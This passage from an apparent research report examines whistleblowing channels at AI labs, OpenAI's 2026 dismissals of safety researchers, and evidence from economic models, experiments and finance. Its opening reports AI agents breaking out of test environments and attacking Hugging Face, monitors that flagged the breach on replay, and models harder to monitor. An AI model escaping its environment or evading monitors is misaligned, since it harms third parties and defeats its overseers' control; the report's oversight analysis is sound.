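OpenAI's own evidence largely supports the two employees. Its technical report describes several warning signs that it missed or failed to act on in the weeks before the breach (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In October, OpenAI also said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That result probably overstates how well the monitors work, since OpenAI tested them on an attack it already understood. As far as anyone knows, the employees did not predict an attack on Hugging Face, but they did identify the weakness that let it go unnoticed.

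OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to Representative Greg Casar's questions about the breach. It has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 other House Democrats. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times story, adds that outside researchers had found flaws exposing staff messages, internal code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first dismissed them too. It also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed agents escaping from their tests.

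The two employees used ordinary email, and their warning reached people with the power to act on it, so a better hotline might not have helped. Those people were also responsible for the release schedule, and nobody independent of them seems to have reviewed their answer. It isn't known whether OpenAI treated the emails as safety concerns under its reporting policy, which would have brought in its compliance team.

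### Public claims

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. He wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for quite some time, so the leadership knew about his concerns before the public did.

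By August 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team, but Altman repeated that 20% of the company's computing resources would go to safety, according to a news story that CapEdge reposted. This promise is easier to keep than the original, because "safety" includes much more than the team's work. The original promise ran until 2027, so a slow first year did not strictly break it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept either promise without figures on how it divides its compute.

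A complaint about Meta from anonymous engineers, included in AIWI's collection, was easier to verify. They said the company had submitted a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 model to a benchmark instead of the version it released. This was true, and Meta had mentioned it in the small print of its launch announcement. LMArena, which ran the benchmark, said afterwards that Meta should have made this clearer.

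Employees can also report a misleading claim to the SEC. Frances Haugen did so in 2021, when she alleged that Facebook (now Meta) had misled investors about the harm its social media products caused. The best-known SEC complaint about an AI lab, which OpenAI whistleblowers filed in 2024, alleged instead that the company's staff agreements illegally discouraged people from going to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to do so. The SEC keeps tips confidential, so there may be other complaints the public doesn't know about. But as of March 2026, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

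### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she was fired for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she flatly denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove that her firing was retaliation. That is probably right, but it also means that outsiders can't rule out the company's account. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because a senior safety executive is likely to have objected to something recently whenever she is fired.

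The October dismissals are better documented because the three researchers published their side. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissals on 1 October. A week later they released a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

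OpenAI says that an investigation found the three fired employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

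Each of the three gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time" and that he made every effort to follow them.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning possible to monitor. According to the letter, he coordinated this with executives and board members, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
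- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also deny leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor to The Information, a technology news site. They mention a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

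Later press reports added a possible explanation. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to him. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but security-conscious people also use them routinely, and the deletions may have destroyed the evidence that would show whether a leak occurred.

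In Balesni's case at least, the two accounts are closer than they first appear. He accepts that he shared materials with outsiders. The disagreement is over whether what remained in them was sensitive and whether he had permission. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the letter describes working norms that had previously allowed this kind of contact. Aschenbrenner told a very similar story about his own dismissal two years earlier. OpenAI may be using its information rules as a pretext, or it may have failed for years to explain to safety staff what they can share. (Where the line on outside evaluators should lie is a question about scope.)

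It isn't known what the three shared, with whom, or which written rules OpenAI says they broke. It also isn't known whether any of them had used the Integrity Line or another formal channel before their dismissal, and their letter doesn't mention one. If none of them did, the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats people who use its channel. The closest thing to a report was Wang's quick admission, which an incident reporting system would normally encourage. OpenAI has not publicly given its version of that episode.

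On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the firings and its security, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether they could be fired for the same thing, so some may play it safe and stop talking to evaluators or raising concerns. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the details, including the privacy of the people it fired. It could still reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, which the three asked for in their letter.

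### What staff told Axios

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on internal debates at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

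An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

Most of these concerns are predictions and judgments, so an investigator could not confirm them the way one could confirm that a test was skipped. The companies' leaders also know about them already. Altman and Anthropic's alignment lead have both publicly endorsed warnings about the pace of development. A reporting channel can bring a hidden fact to leaders' attention, but it helps an employee less when leaders know the facts and have reached a different conclusion.

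### What collections of cases can show

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news articles and academic sources to fill in 58 fields, such as whom the person told and what happened to their career. Where facts were missing, they gave a range whose lower figure counts every unknown case as a "no" and whose upper figure counts it as a "yes".

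Half of the whistleblowers (15 of 30) first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged at least 40% of the whistleblowers, and fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43%. This suggests that a company could get more reports by visibly acting on the ones it receives, as well as by protecting the people who make them.

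The percentages are rough. With only 30 cases, the true retaliation rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%, even if the lists were representative of all whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they aren't, because the sample contains only famous cases in which the person got the story out. Retaliation probably makes a case more newsworthy, so the rate for ordinary reports could be much lower. Beri and Baker point out that a separate study also found whistleblowers moving towards outsiders over time, which supports the direction of the pattern but not the exact figures.

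The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) identified more than 70 whistleblower cases and has published 22, of which six involve named people and 16 rely on anonymous sources. It classifies four of the six named cases as reported internally first: Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. It classifies the other two, Haugen and the Right to Warn group (which includes Kokotajlo), as external only.

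These people fared very differently. Jones still works at Microsoft, which changed its image generator after he complained publicly. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he remains unemployed.

The 16 anonymous cases are weaker evidence about internal channels. AIWI says the channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in each case, but its summaries seldom record whether the source had tried one. Some cases, such as a former Pentagon official's criticism of an xAI contract, also have little to do with lab staff reporting a safety concern. One case is directly relevant to confidentiality. According to a single anonymous source, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information. The same tool could presumably help identify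 an anonymous reporter.

The share of people who reported internally first depends heavily on how researchers collect their cases. It was half in Beri and Baker's sample, two-thirds among AIWI's named cases, and more than nine in ten in the retaliation lawsuits that Kohn and colleagues studied. These figures don't show how often lab employees use internal channels or how often those channels work.

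Public cases are a poor measure of how often a lab fixes the concerns its staff raise, because concerns that a company quietly fixes rarely become public. Suppose one lab receives 100 valid concerns in a year and fixes 90, while another receives 12 and fixes two. Each ignores ten, and three of the ten people ignored at each lab go to the press. Journalists would find three ignored warnings at each lab, although the first fixed 90% of its concerns and the second only 17%.

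A lab may have no public cases because its staff are too frightened to talk to anyone. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai as of late 2025. Fear is one possible reason, but journalists may also have few sources there.

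## Economic models and laboratory experiments on how wide protection should be

Economists can use models and laboratory games to study how many valid concerns staff keep to themselves and how many false ones they would file under looser rules. Public cases don't reveal either number, but in a model or game the researchers know who misbehaved and can change the rules that protect reporters. Much of this work concerns the trade-off between a narrow scope of protection, which leaves some serious problems unreported, and a broad one, which may bring in so many reports that the people checking them overlook the serious ones.

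### A lab with 40 investigations a year

Suppose a lab can fully investigate 40 reports a year. Under a narrow rule that protects only reports about breaches of the lab's safety framework, staff file 10 reports, of which 5 are serious. The lab investigates all 10 and finds all 5 serious problems.

Under a broad rule that protects any honest safety concern, staff file 100 reports, of which 15 are serious. If the lab investigates 40 of them at random, it finds 6 serious problems on average. It does four times as many investigations to find one more serious problem.

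The result is much better if someone screens the reports first. A screen that passes 80% of the serious reports and 20% of the rest lets through 12 serious reports and 17 others. The lab can investigate all 29, so it finds 12 serious problems.

But the broad rule might instead draw 400 reports, with the same 15 serious ones among them. If the lab picks 40 at random, it will find only 1.5 serious ones on average. The same screen would pass 89 reports, which is more than the lab can handle. If the lab picks 40 of those at random, it will find about 5.4 serious ones on average, hardly more than it would have found under the narrow rule.

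The right scope therefore depends on triage. With these numbers and random choice, the broad rule beats the narrow one only if it draws fewer than 120 reports. With the screen, it can draw about 435. A lab could also investigate the 10 framework reports first and fill its other 30 places at random. It would then find about 8 serious problems among 100 reports and nearly 6 among 400, so it would never do worse than under the narrow rule. This is a good reason to protect more kinds of report than the lab can fully investigate, provided that whoever does the triage can recognise the most important kinds. (The example is generous to broad rules in one respect, since reading 400 reports takes time that could have gone into investigations.)

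A lab's other rules also affect how many weak reports it gets. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to. When the fines are too high, banks report even barely suspicious transactions, and the authorities learn less despite receiving more reports. A lab might cause the same problem by punishing staff who fail to report. In Italy, however, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

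### Belief or proof

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested how the requirements for protection change behaviour. They recruited 600 students at the University of Hamburg for a game with four roles: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. In each of 30 rounds, the employer chose whether to misbehave, which earned the employer money at the bystander's expense. The employee could then report the employer to the prosecutor. The prosecutor saw whether there was a report, but had to pay to find out whether the employer had misbehaved. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, unless the employee was protected.

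Each employee had a 50% chance of being less productive than a replacement. Employers had a financial reason to dismiss the less productive employees regardless of their behavior, so these employees had a motive to file a false report if reporting alone protected them from dismissal.

The table compares three of the rules. The belief rule protected anyone who made a report, and it represents laws that require only a reasonable belief. The proof rule protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour.

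| | No protection | Belief rule | Proof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would report real misbehaviour (low / high productivity) | 76% / 64% | 97% / 89% | 92% / 80% |
| Would file a false report (low / high productivity) | 23% / 14% | 81% / 38% | 19% / 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers who misbehaved (with low- / high-productivity employee) | 38% / 42% | 39% / 56% | 20% / 46% |

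Both kinds of protection made employees more willing to report real misbehaviour. But the belief rule also led to many more false reports, and prosecutors investigated a smaller share of what they received.

The payoffs justified the prosecutors' caution. Prosecutors lost 20 points for an unnecessary investigation or for ignoring real misbehaviour, and 10 points for investigating real misbehaviour. If *p* is the share of reports that are true, investigating a report loses 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) points on average, and ignoring it loses 20*p*. Investigating therefore loses fewer points only when *p* is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, but under the belief rule only 58% were.

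Some prosecutors kept investigating anyway, apparently because they cared about the bystander. Under the belief rule, those who split money equally in a separate game were an estimated 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything. But the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 73% in the first ten rounds to 57% in the last ten.

These figures imply that employees reported, and prosecutors then investigated, roughly 65% of misbehaviour without protection, 60% under the belief rule and 68% under the proof rule. The differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but the extra true reports under the belief rule didn't lead to the extra detection one might expect. Misbehaviour didn't fall either, although the model predicted it would.

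These findings do not show that labs should demand proof. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier draft, argued that stricter requirements led to better outcomes, but the 2018 version says that the proof rule is "not meant as a policy recommendation". One reason is that it can take a long time for a correct report to be vindicated. In *Heinisch v. Germany*, a nurse who had correctly reported her employer lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her. Another reason is that investigators make mistakes. In a variant of the proof rule where investigations missed 30% of real misbehaviour, true reports fell only slightly, to 86% and 76%, but employers misbehaved more often.

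The game also makes false reports look more harmful than they would probably be at a lab. Employees in the game knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so every false report was a lie. At a lab, the engineer who notices 80 missing tasks doesn't know why they are missing, and under a proof rule she would lose her protection if the cause turned out to be a server failure. Prosecutors in the game couldn't read the reports, so they couldn't triage them, whereas a colleague at a lab with access to the logs could quickly confirm that the run had stopped at task 120. Employers in the game couldn't dismiss a protected employee at all, but SB 53 lets an employer dismiss a reporter for unrelated reasons, so a poor performer has much less to gain from a false report.

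The experiment is better evidence about investigators. If most reports they receive are baseless, they will probably check fewer of the valid ones too, and a promise to read every report may not prevent that.

### Why zero reports can mean anything

In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) modeled how a manager can misbehave without being reported. The model has a manager, an employee who sees what he does, and an authority that decides whether to investigate. The manager never sees the employee's report, but he sees whether an investigation takes place and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if one does.

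Suppose the authority investigates whenever the employee reports and never otherwise. An investigation then proves that she reported. The manager can silence her by threatening severe retaliation, which he never has to carry out because she doesn't report. The authority receives no reports, and the manager misbehaves freely. Anonymity doesn't help, since only one person could have made the report.

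If the authority also investigates some managers about whom nobody has complained, the employee could be punished even if she says nothing, so silence protects her less. The threat also becomes a greater burden on the manager, who has to punish a loyal employee whenever a random investigation happens.

The ratio between the two investigation rates determines how much a manager can learn from an investigation about whether the employee reported. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use in one illustration, their formula implies that the best policy is to investigate 50% of managers after a complaint and about 5% without one. Under that policy, the manager behaves well and nobody retaliates. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the main conclusion that if an authority's response depends too heavily on reports, it will stop receiving them.

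A lab could hardly justify ignoring half its complaints at random when one of them might concern a dangerous model. It could instead investigate every serious complaint and also randomly audit some test runs that nobody had complained about. In the same illustration, investigating every complaint would require a random audit rate of about 10%. The head of testing then couldn't infer from an investigation that one of the five people who opened the logs had reported him. The audits wouldn't hide the complaint if the investigator's first question was about task 120, and each audit would use some of the lab's limited capacity to investigate.

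Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked listed companies' accounts, investigated only when it received a complaint. It then began examining 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Auditors may have complained more because they could now do so without their clients knowing who had prompted the investigation. But European accounting standards were changing at the same time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who report the case, call it an anecdote.

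Random investigations also burden honest managers, some of whom may see less reason to behave well if they face investigation anyway. They also help conceal malicious employees who want to get an honest manager into trouble.

In the model, a given number of complaints under any single investigation policy is consistent with every level of misbehaviour, from none to universal. Counting reports under one policy therefore can't show how much misbehaviour there is. Zero complaints may mean good behaviour or successful threats. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that if the number of reports doesn't change after an organisation introduces protection, the protection may have done nothing, or staff may have become more willing to report while managers misbehave less.

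The authority can learn more by doubling both investigation rates, which keeps their ratio the same. Any change in the share of managers who attract complaints then gives a minimum estimate of how far misbehaviour has fallen. For example, if that share drops from 30% to 12%, at least 18 in every 100 managers have stopped misbehaving. This method requires many comparable managers, which a single lab doesn't have. Some surveys use randomness in a similar way, adding noise to people's answers so that no single answer can incriminate anyone.

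### When a report needs witnesses

Protecting the person who reports may not be enough if the investigator also needs that person's colleagues to confirm what happened. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a whistleblower, a group of colleagues and the management of a British hospital trust. Colleagues who support the report expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may stay quiet even when they believe it. In the model, job protection can therefore increase the number of reports without increasing the share that management accepts as true. At a lab, someone who signed off on the shortened test might stay quiet for the same reason. Ercole has no data on how common this is, but the theory implies that a low substantiation rate (the share of closed reports found at least partly true) could reflect silent witnesses as well as false reports.

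Harsh penalties can also make reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person who could abuse several potential victims, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment is large compared with the gain from the crime, the victims' reports can become almost uninformative, and crime becomes likely. One remedy is a lighter punishment. This gives some theoretical support for handling errors without blame, as incident reporting systems do, although the model is about deliberate abuse, not mistakes.

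### Rewards, duty and public approval

AI lab staff who hold equity may benefit from the conduct they would report. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, put 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in a similar position. Managers could break a rule to double a bonus fund they shared with their employees, at a cost to six people playing the public. Employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost them $2.50, but in some sessions it also earned them a $5 reward.

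About a third of the 206 employees were willing to report. When members of the public didn't know that the misconduct had cost them money, the reward raised the share willing to report from 19% to 59%.

In some sessions, members of the public could also send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. When the public couldn't see the harm, the prospect of these messages reduced reporting from 19% to 9% without a reward and from 59% to 40% with one. When the public could see the harm, the prospect of messages raised reporting from 21% to 57% with a reward and made no clear difference without one. Each percentage is based on only about 26 employees, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

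Outsiders usually can't see the harm from a skipped safety test, so a lab employee who reports one might reasonably expect more disapproval than praise. That is a reason for confidentiality. But Butler and colleagues didn't test disapproval from co-workers, which may matter more to someone using an internal channel.

Rewards can discourage some reports if they come with a minimum threshold. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, in which 166 graduate accounting students judged how likely someone was to report a fraud. They thought a reward would make reporting more likely if the fraud was large enough to qualify, but less likely if it was too small. Staff might similarly conclude from SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk that smaller dangers aren't worth reporting, although the experiment tested rewards,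 not legal protection.

There is less reason to worry that rewards for external reports will stop people from using the internal channel. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, which combined hypothetical cases with a measure of how much people care about others, argues that people with a sense of duty respond to such rewards but remain committed to reporting internally. People may overstate that commitment when answering hypothetical questions.

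### Students and real employees

None of these experiments can show how often engineers at an AI lab would report a problem. A student who lost their job in the Hamburg game lost 40 points, worth €2.67 if that round counted towards their pay, while Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. The students also played with a new random group each round, whereas an engineer who delays a launch has to keep working with the people she delayed. But she may believe that lives are at stake, which could make her more willing to report than the students were.

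An effect found in the laboratory can reverse outside it. Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report absent colleagues in a confidential phone survey, described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*. When the reports could lead to punishment, offering a reward cut the share of employees who reported anyone from 15% to 10%. When Fiorin guaranteed that the government would not see the reports, the reward raised the share from 6% to 12%. In later interviews, 69% of employees had reservations about paid reporting, while 42% thought unpaid reporting was wrong. Many considered it immoral to take money for informing on a colleague.

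These were real employees informing on real colleagues, although Afghan schools, many in small, close communities, are very different from AI labs. When no reward was offered, the employees reported more often if the government might act on what they said, which suggests many wanted the absences to stop. Despite the promise of confidentiality, about three-quarters thought reporting could cause them problems, and this group was about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the rest.

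## Finance: which reports led to action and which were ignored

Finance has records of what companies do with real reports, which experiments on how people respond to a rule can't show. Listed companies have run anonymous hotlines for about two decades, and official inquiries have traced several ignored warnings from the person who raised them to the people who did nothing.

### Two million hotline reports

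In 2018 NAVEX Global, the leading supplier of employee hotlines, gave two professors, Welch and Stubben, access to more than 2 million anonymised internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. Their paper, *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, smaller settlements and fewer fines.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study that compared how actively staff used each company's internal hotline, measured partly by the number of reports, with the company's later legal troubles. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use went with 3.9% fewer material lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, it went with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements. If hotline use followed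 a bell curve, an increase of that size would take an average company past about a third of the others. So if a typical company paid $10 million in settlements over three years, one with hotline use one standard deviation higher paid about $8 million.

Companies with busy hotlines were in less legal trouble than others, and they didn't face more complaints to regulators. If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct, they should have been in more legal trouble. The professors think this is because managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues.

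That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. The companies whose hotlines received more reports were also older, more profitable and better governed, and showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Good management might both win employees' trust and prevent lawsuits, even if nobody acted on the reports. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but not easily for trust. A company that hears about a grievance early may also settle it quietly, which would reduce lawsuits without fixing the cause. And some hotlines may receive few reports because they don't work. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, found obstacles to reporting at a fifth of the nearly 250 firms he contacted.

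The result is still useful to a lab, mainly as a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news. It is less informative about catastrophic risk, since most of the reports concerned ordinary matters such as harassment, theft and workplace safety, and a skipped weapons test may never lead to a lawsuit.

In a second study, Welch and Stubben looked at which reports helped companies avoid lawsuits and fines. Second-hand reports were more useful on average than first-hand ones. A witness usually knows more than someone repeating what the witness said, but many first-hand reports are minor complaints on the reporter's own behalf, such as a broken thermostat. Second-hand reports are more likely to accuse a colleague of something serious.

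Reports with few details were also particularly useful. Compliance officers told the professors that some employees send a vague message to see who responds, then explain the rest in person once they trust the responder. This works best if the handler can talk to the reporter, and 71.5% of reporters gave their names. At a lab, a message that only said "someone should check the biology run" could come from an engineer who knows exactly what is missing. A triage team that ranked reports by level of detail would put hers near the bottom.

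Managers seem to pay more attention to the more serious categories of report. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* notes that companies reviewed reports about accounting, retaliation or the involvement of managers more often than complaints about human resources. It also describes an exception at MiMedx, a US medical company. In November 2016, employees told corporate officials that the company was "channel stuffing", or shipping customers more than they needed in order to book sales early. MiMedx denied it and sued two of the employees. An internal investigation later confirmed misconduct, and the company had to correct its accounts.

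### Who exposes corporate fraud

Hotline records can't show how often fraud comes to light in other ways. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, instead started with known frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who had exposed each one.

The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded smaller or foreign companies, dismissed cases and small settlements, among others, which left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they read roughly 800 news articles to identify who first exposed it. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for exposing it.

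The company's own governance exposed the fraud in 64 of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
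| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Others | about 11% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but most frauds came to light without them. AI labs probably can't count on outsiders to find problems in the same way. Short sellers and analysts can find fraud by studying accounts and industry trends, but public information would not reveal that a test stopped at task 120.

Dyck and colleagues also found that money made a difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and a US law, the False Claims Act, gives people who expose fraud against the government 15–30% of what it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections led more employees to come forward.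 The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. These changes rest on small numbers, but they suggest that giving someone a duty to look for fraud can matter as much as protecting people who happen to see it.

Employees who blew the whistle often suffered for it. The whistleblower stayed unnamed in 45% of the employee cases. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee allegedly was fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities. The 82% figure probably comes from fewer than 20 cases, all of them public scandals. The sample excludes frauds that companies stopped early, so the researchers say they can't judge how well internal controls work.

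### Tips to the SEC

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. The agency turned down 275 others who had applied for an award. (Since an award can come years after the tip, dividing 48 by 27,000 would not give a success rate.)

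Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips, after sending over 14,000 the year before. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the agency received about 11,000 tips from everyone else in both 2023 and 2024. The total number of tips therefore made interest in the programme seem to be growing quickly in those years, when it was flat. A lab is much smaller, so a single prolific employee could distort its numbers even more.

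The 2025 report does not give the share of rewarded insiders who had first told their employer. Platt points out in *Going Dark(er)* that the SEC published that figure every year from 2014 to 2021 and then dropped it without explanation. In fiscal year 2021, about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders (SEC, 2022). More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew. Mazzella and Schulman, in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting*, put the number of insiders at roughly 65, about 16 of whom had gone straight to the SEC. In earlier years, more than 80% of rewarded insiders had tried internal channels first.

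In about 49 cases, someone in the company could have known about the violation before the SEC did. This shows that most of these insiders weren't trying to bypass their employer when they reported outside the company. We can't conclude that internal channels usually fail, because problems that companies fixed early are mostly missing here, as they are from the public cases at AI labs.

A few SEC awards went to whistleblowers whose internal reports worked, at least eventually. In 2024 the SEC paid more than $37 million to a whistleblower whose persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate and then report itself, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Another whistleblower reported repeatedly inside before going to the SEC, and received $114 million in 2020 after what the agency called serious personal and professional hardship.

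#### What made a tip usable

The SEC's descriptions of its awards suggest that its investigators value information that covers most of the misconduct and arrives while it is still going on. In one case two people reported the same scheme, and the first received twice as much as the second for providing broader and more current information. In 2025 the agency reduced eight awards because the recipients had waited too long to report.

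The help whistleblowers give after their first tip is often just as important as the tip. They have explained complicated transactions, named key witnesses and told investigators which documents to demand. In 2024, 27 award recipients had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 had contributed to one that was already open. A researcher quoted in ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) says whistleblowers also deter misconduct, whether or not their tip started the case.

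Usable tips can also come from outsiders. In 2021 the SEC paid $110 million to someone who had analysed public information with unusual skill. But these descriptions cover only successful tips. Platt notes that the SEC doesn't publish statistics comparing successful and unsuccessful tips, so people outside the agency can't tell whether the failed tips lacked these qualities or whether staff missed some good ones.

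The SEC's preference for detailed, well-documented tips is in some tension with Welch and Stubben's finding that sparse reports are valuable. I think the difference comes from how many reports each recipient can follow up.

 The SEC has to choose among thousands of strangers, while a company can send someone down the corridor to ask what the message meant.

### Wells Fargo: one pattern treated as thousands of cases

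The US bank Wells Fargo set such demanding sales targets that branch staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over about 2 million possibly unauthorised accounts. It had dismissed about 5,300 people for this over five years.

The bank had known about the problem for much longer. In an April 2017 report on their inquiry, its independent directors described a 2004 memo in which the bank's own investigators reported that cases of staff cheating on sales targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigators wrote that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs, and suggested that the bank consider reducing or removing the targets, but the pressure to sell continued.

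The directors found that the legal department, human resources and other control staff tended to handle each complaint or lawsuit separately. They checked whether a particular banker had opened a particular account and, if so, dismissed the banker. Each of those decisions may have been correct, but nobody with enough authority looked at the cases together and asked why so many bankers were doing the same thing. The risk officer for the branch network reported to Carrie Tolstedt, the executive who ran it and whose targets caused the misconduct. In May 2015, management told the board's risk committee about 230 dismissals. The directors learned of roughly 5,000 more from the 2016 settlement.

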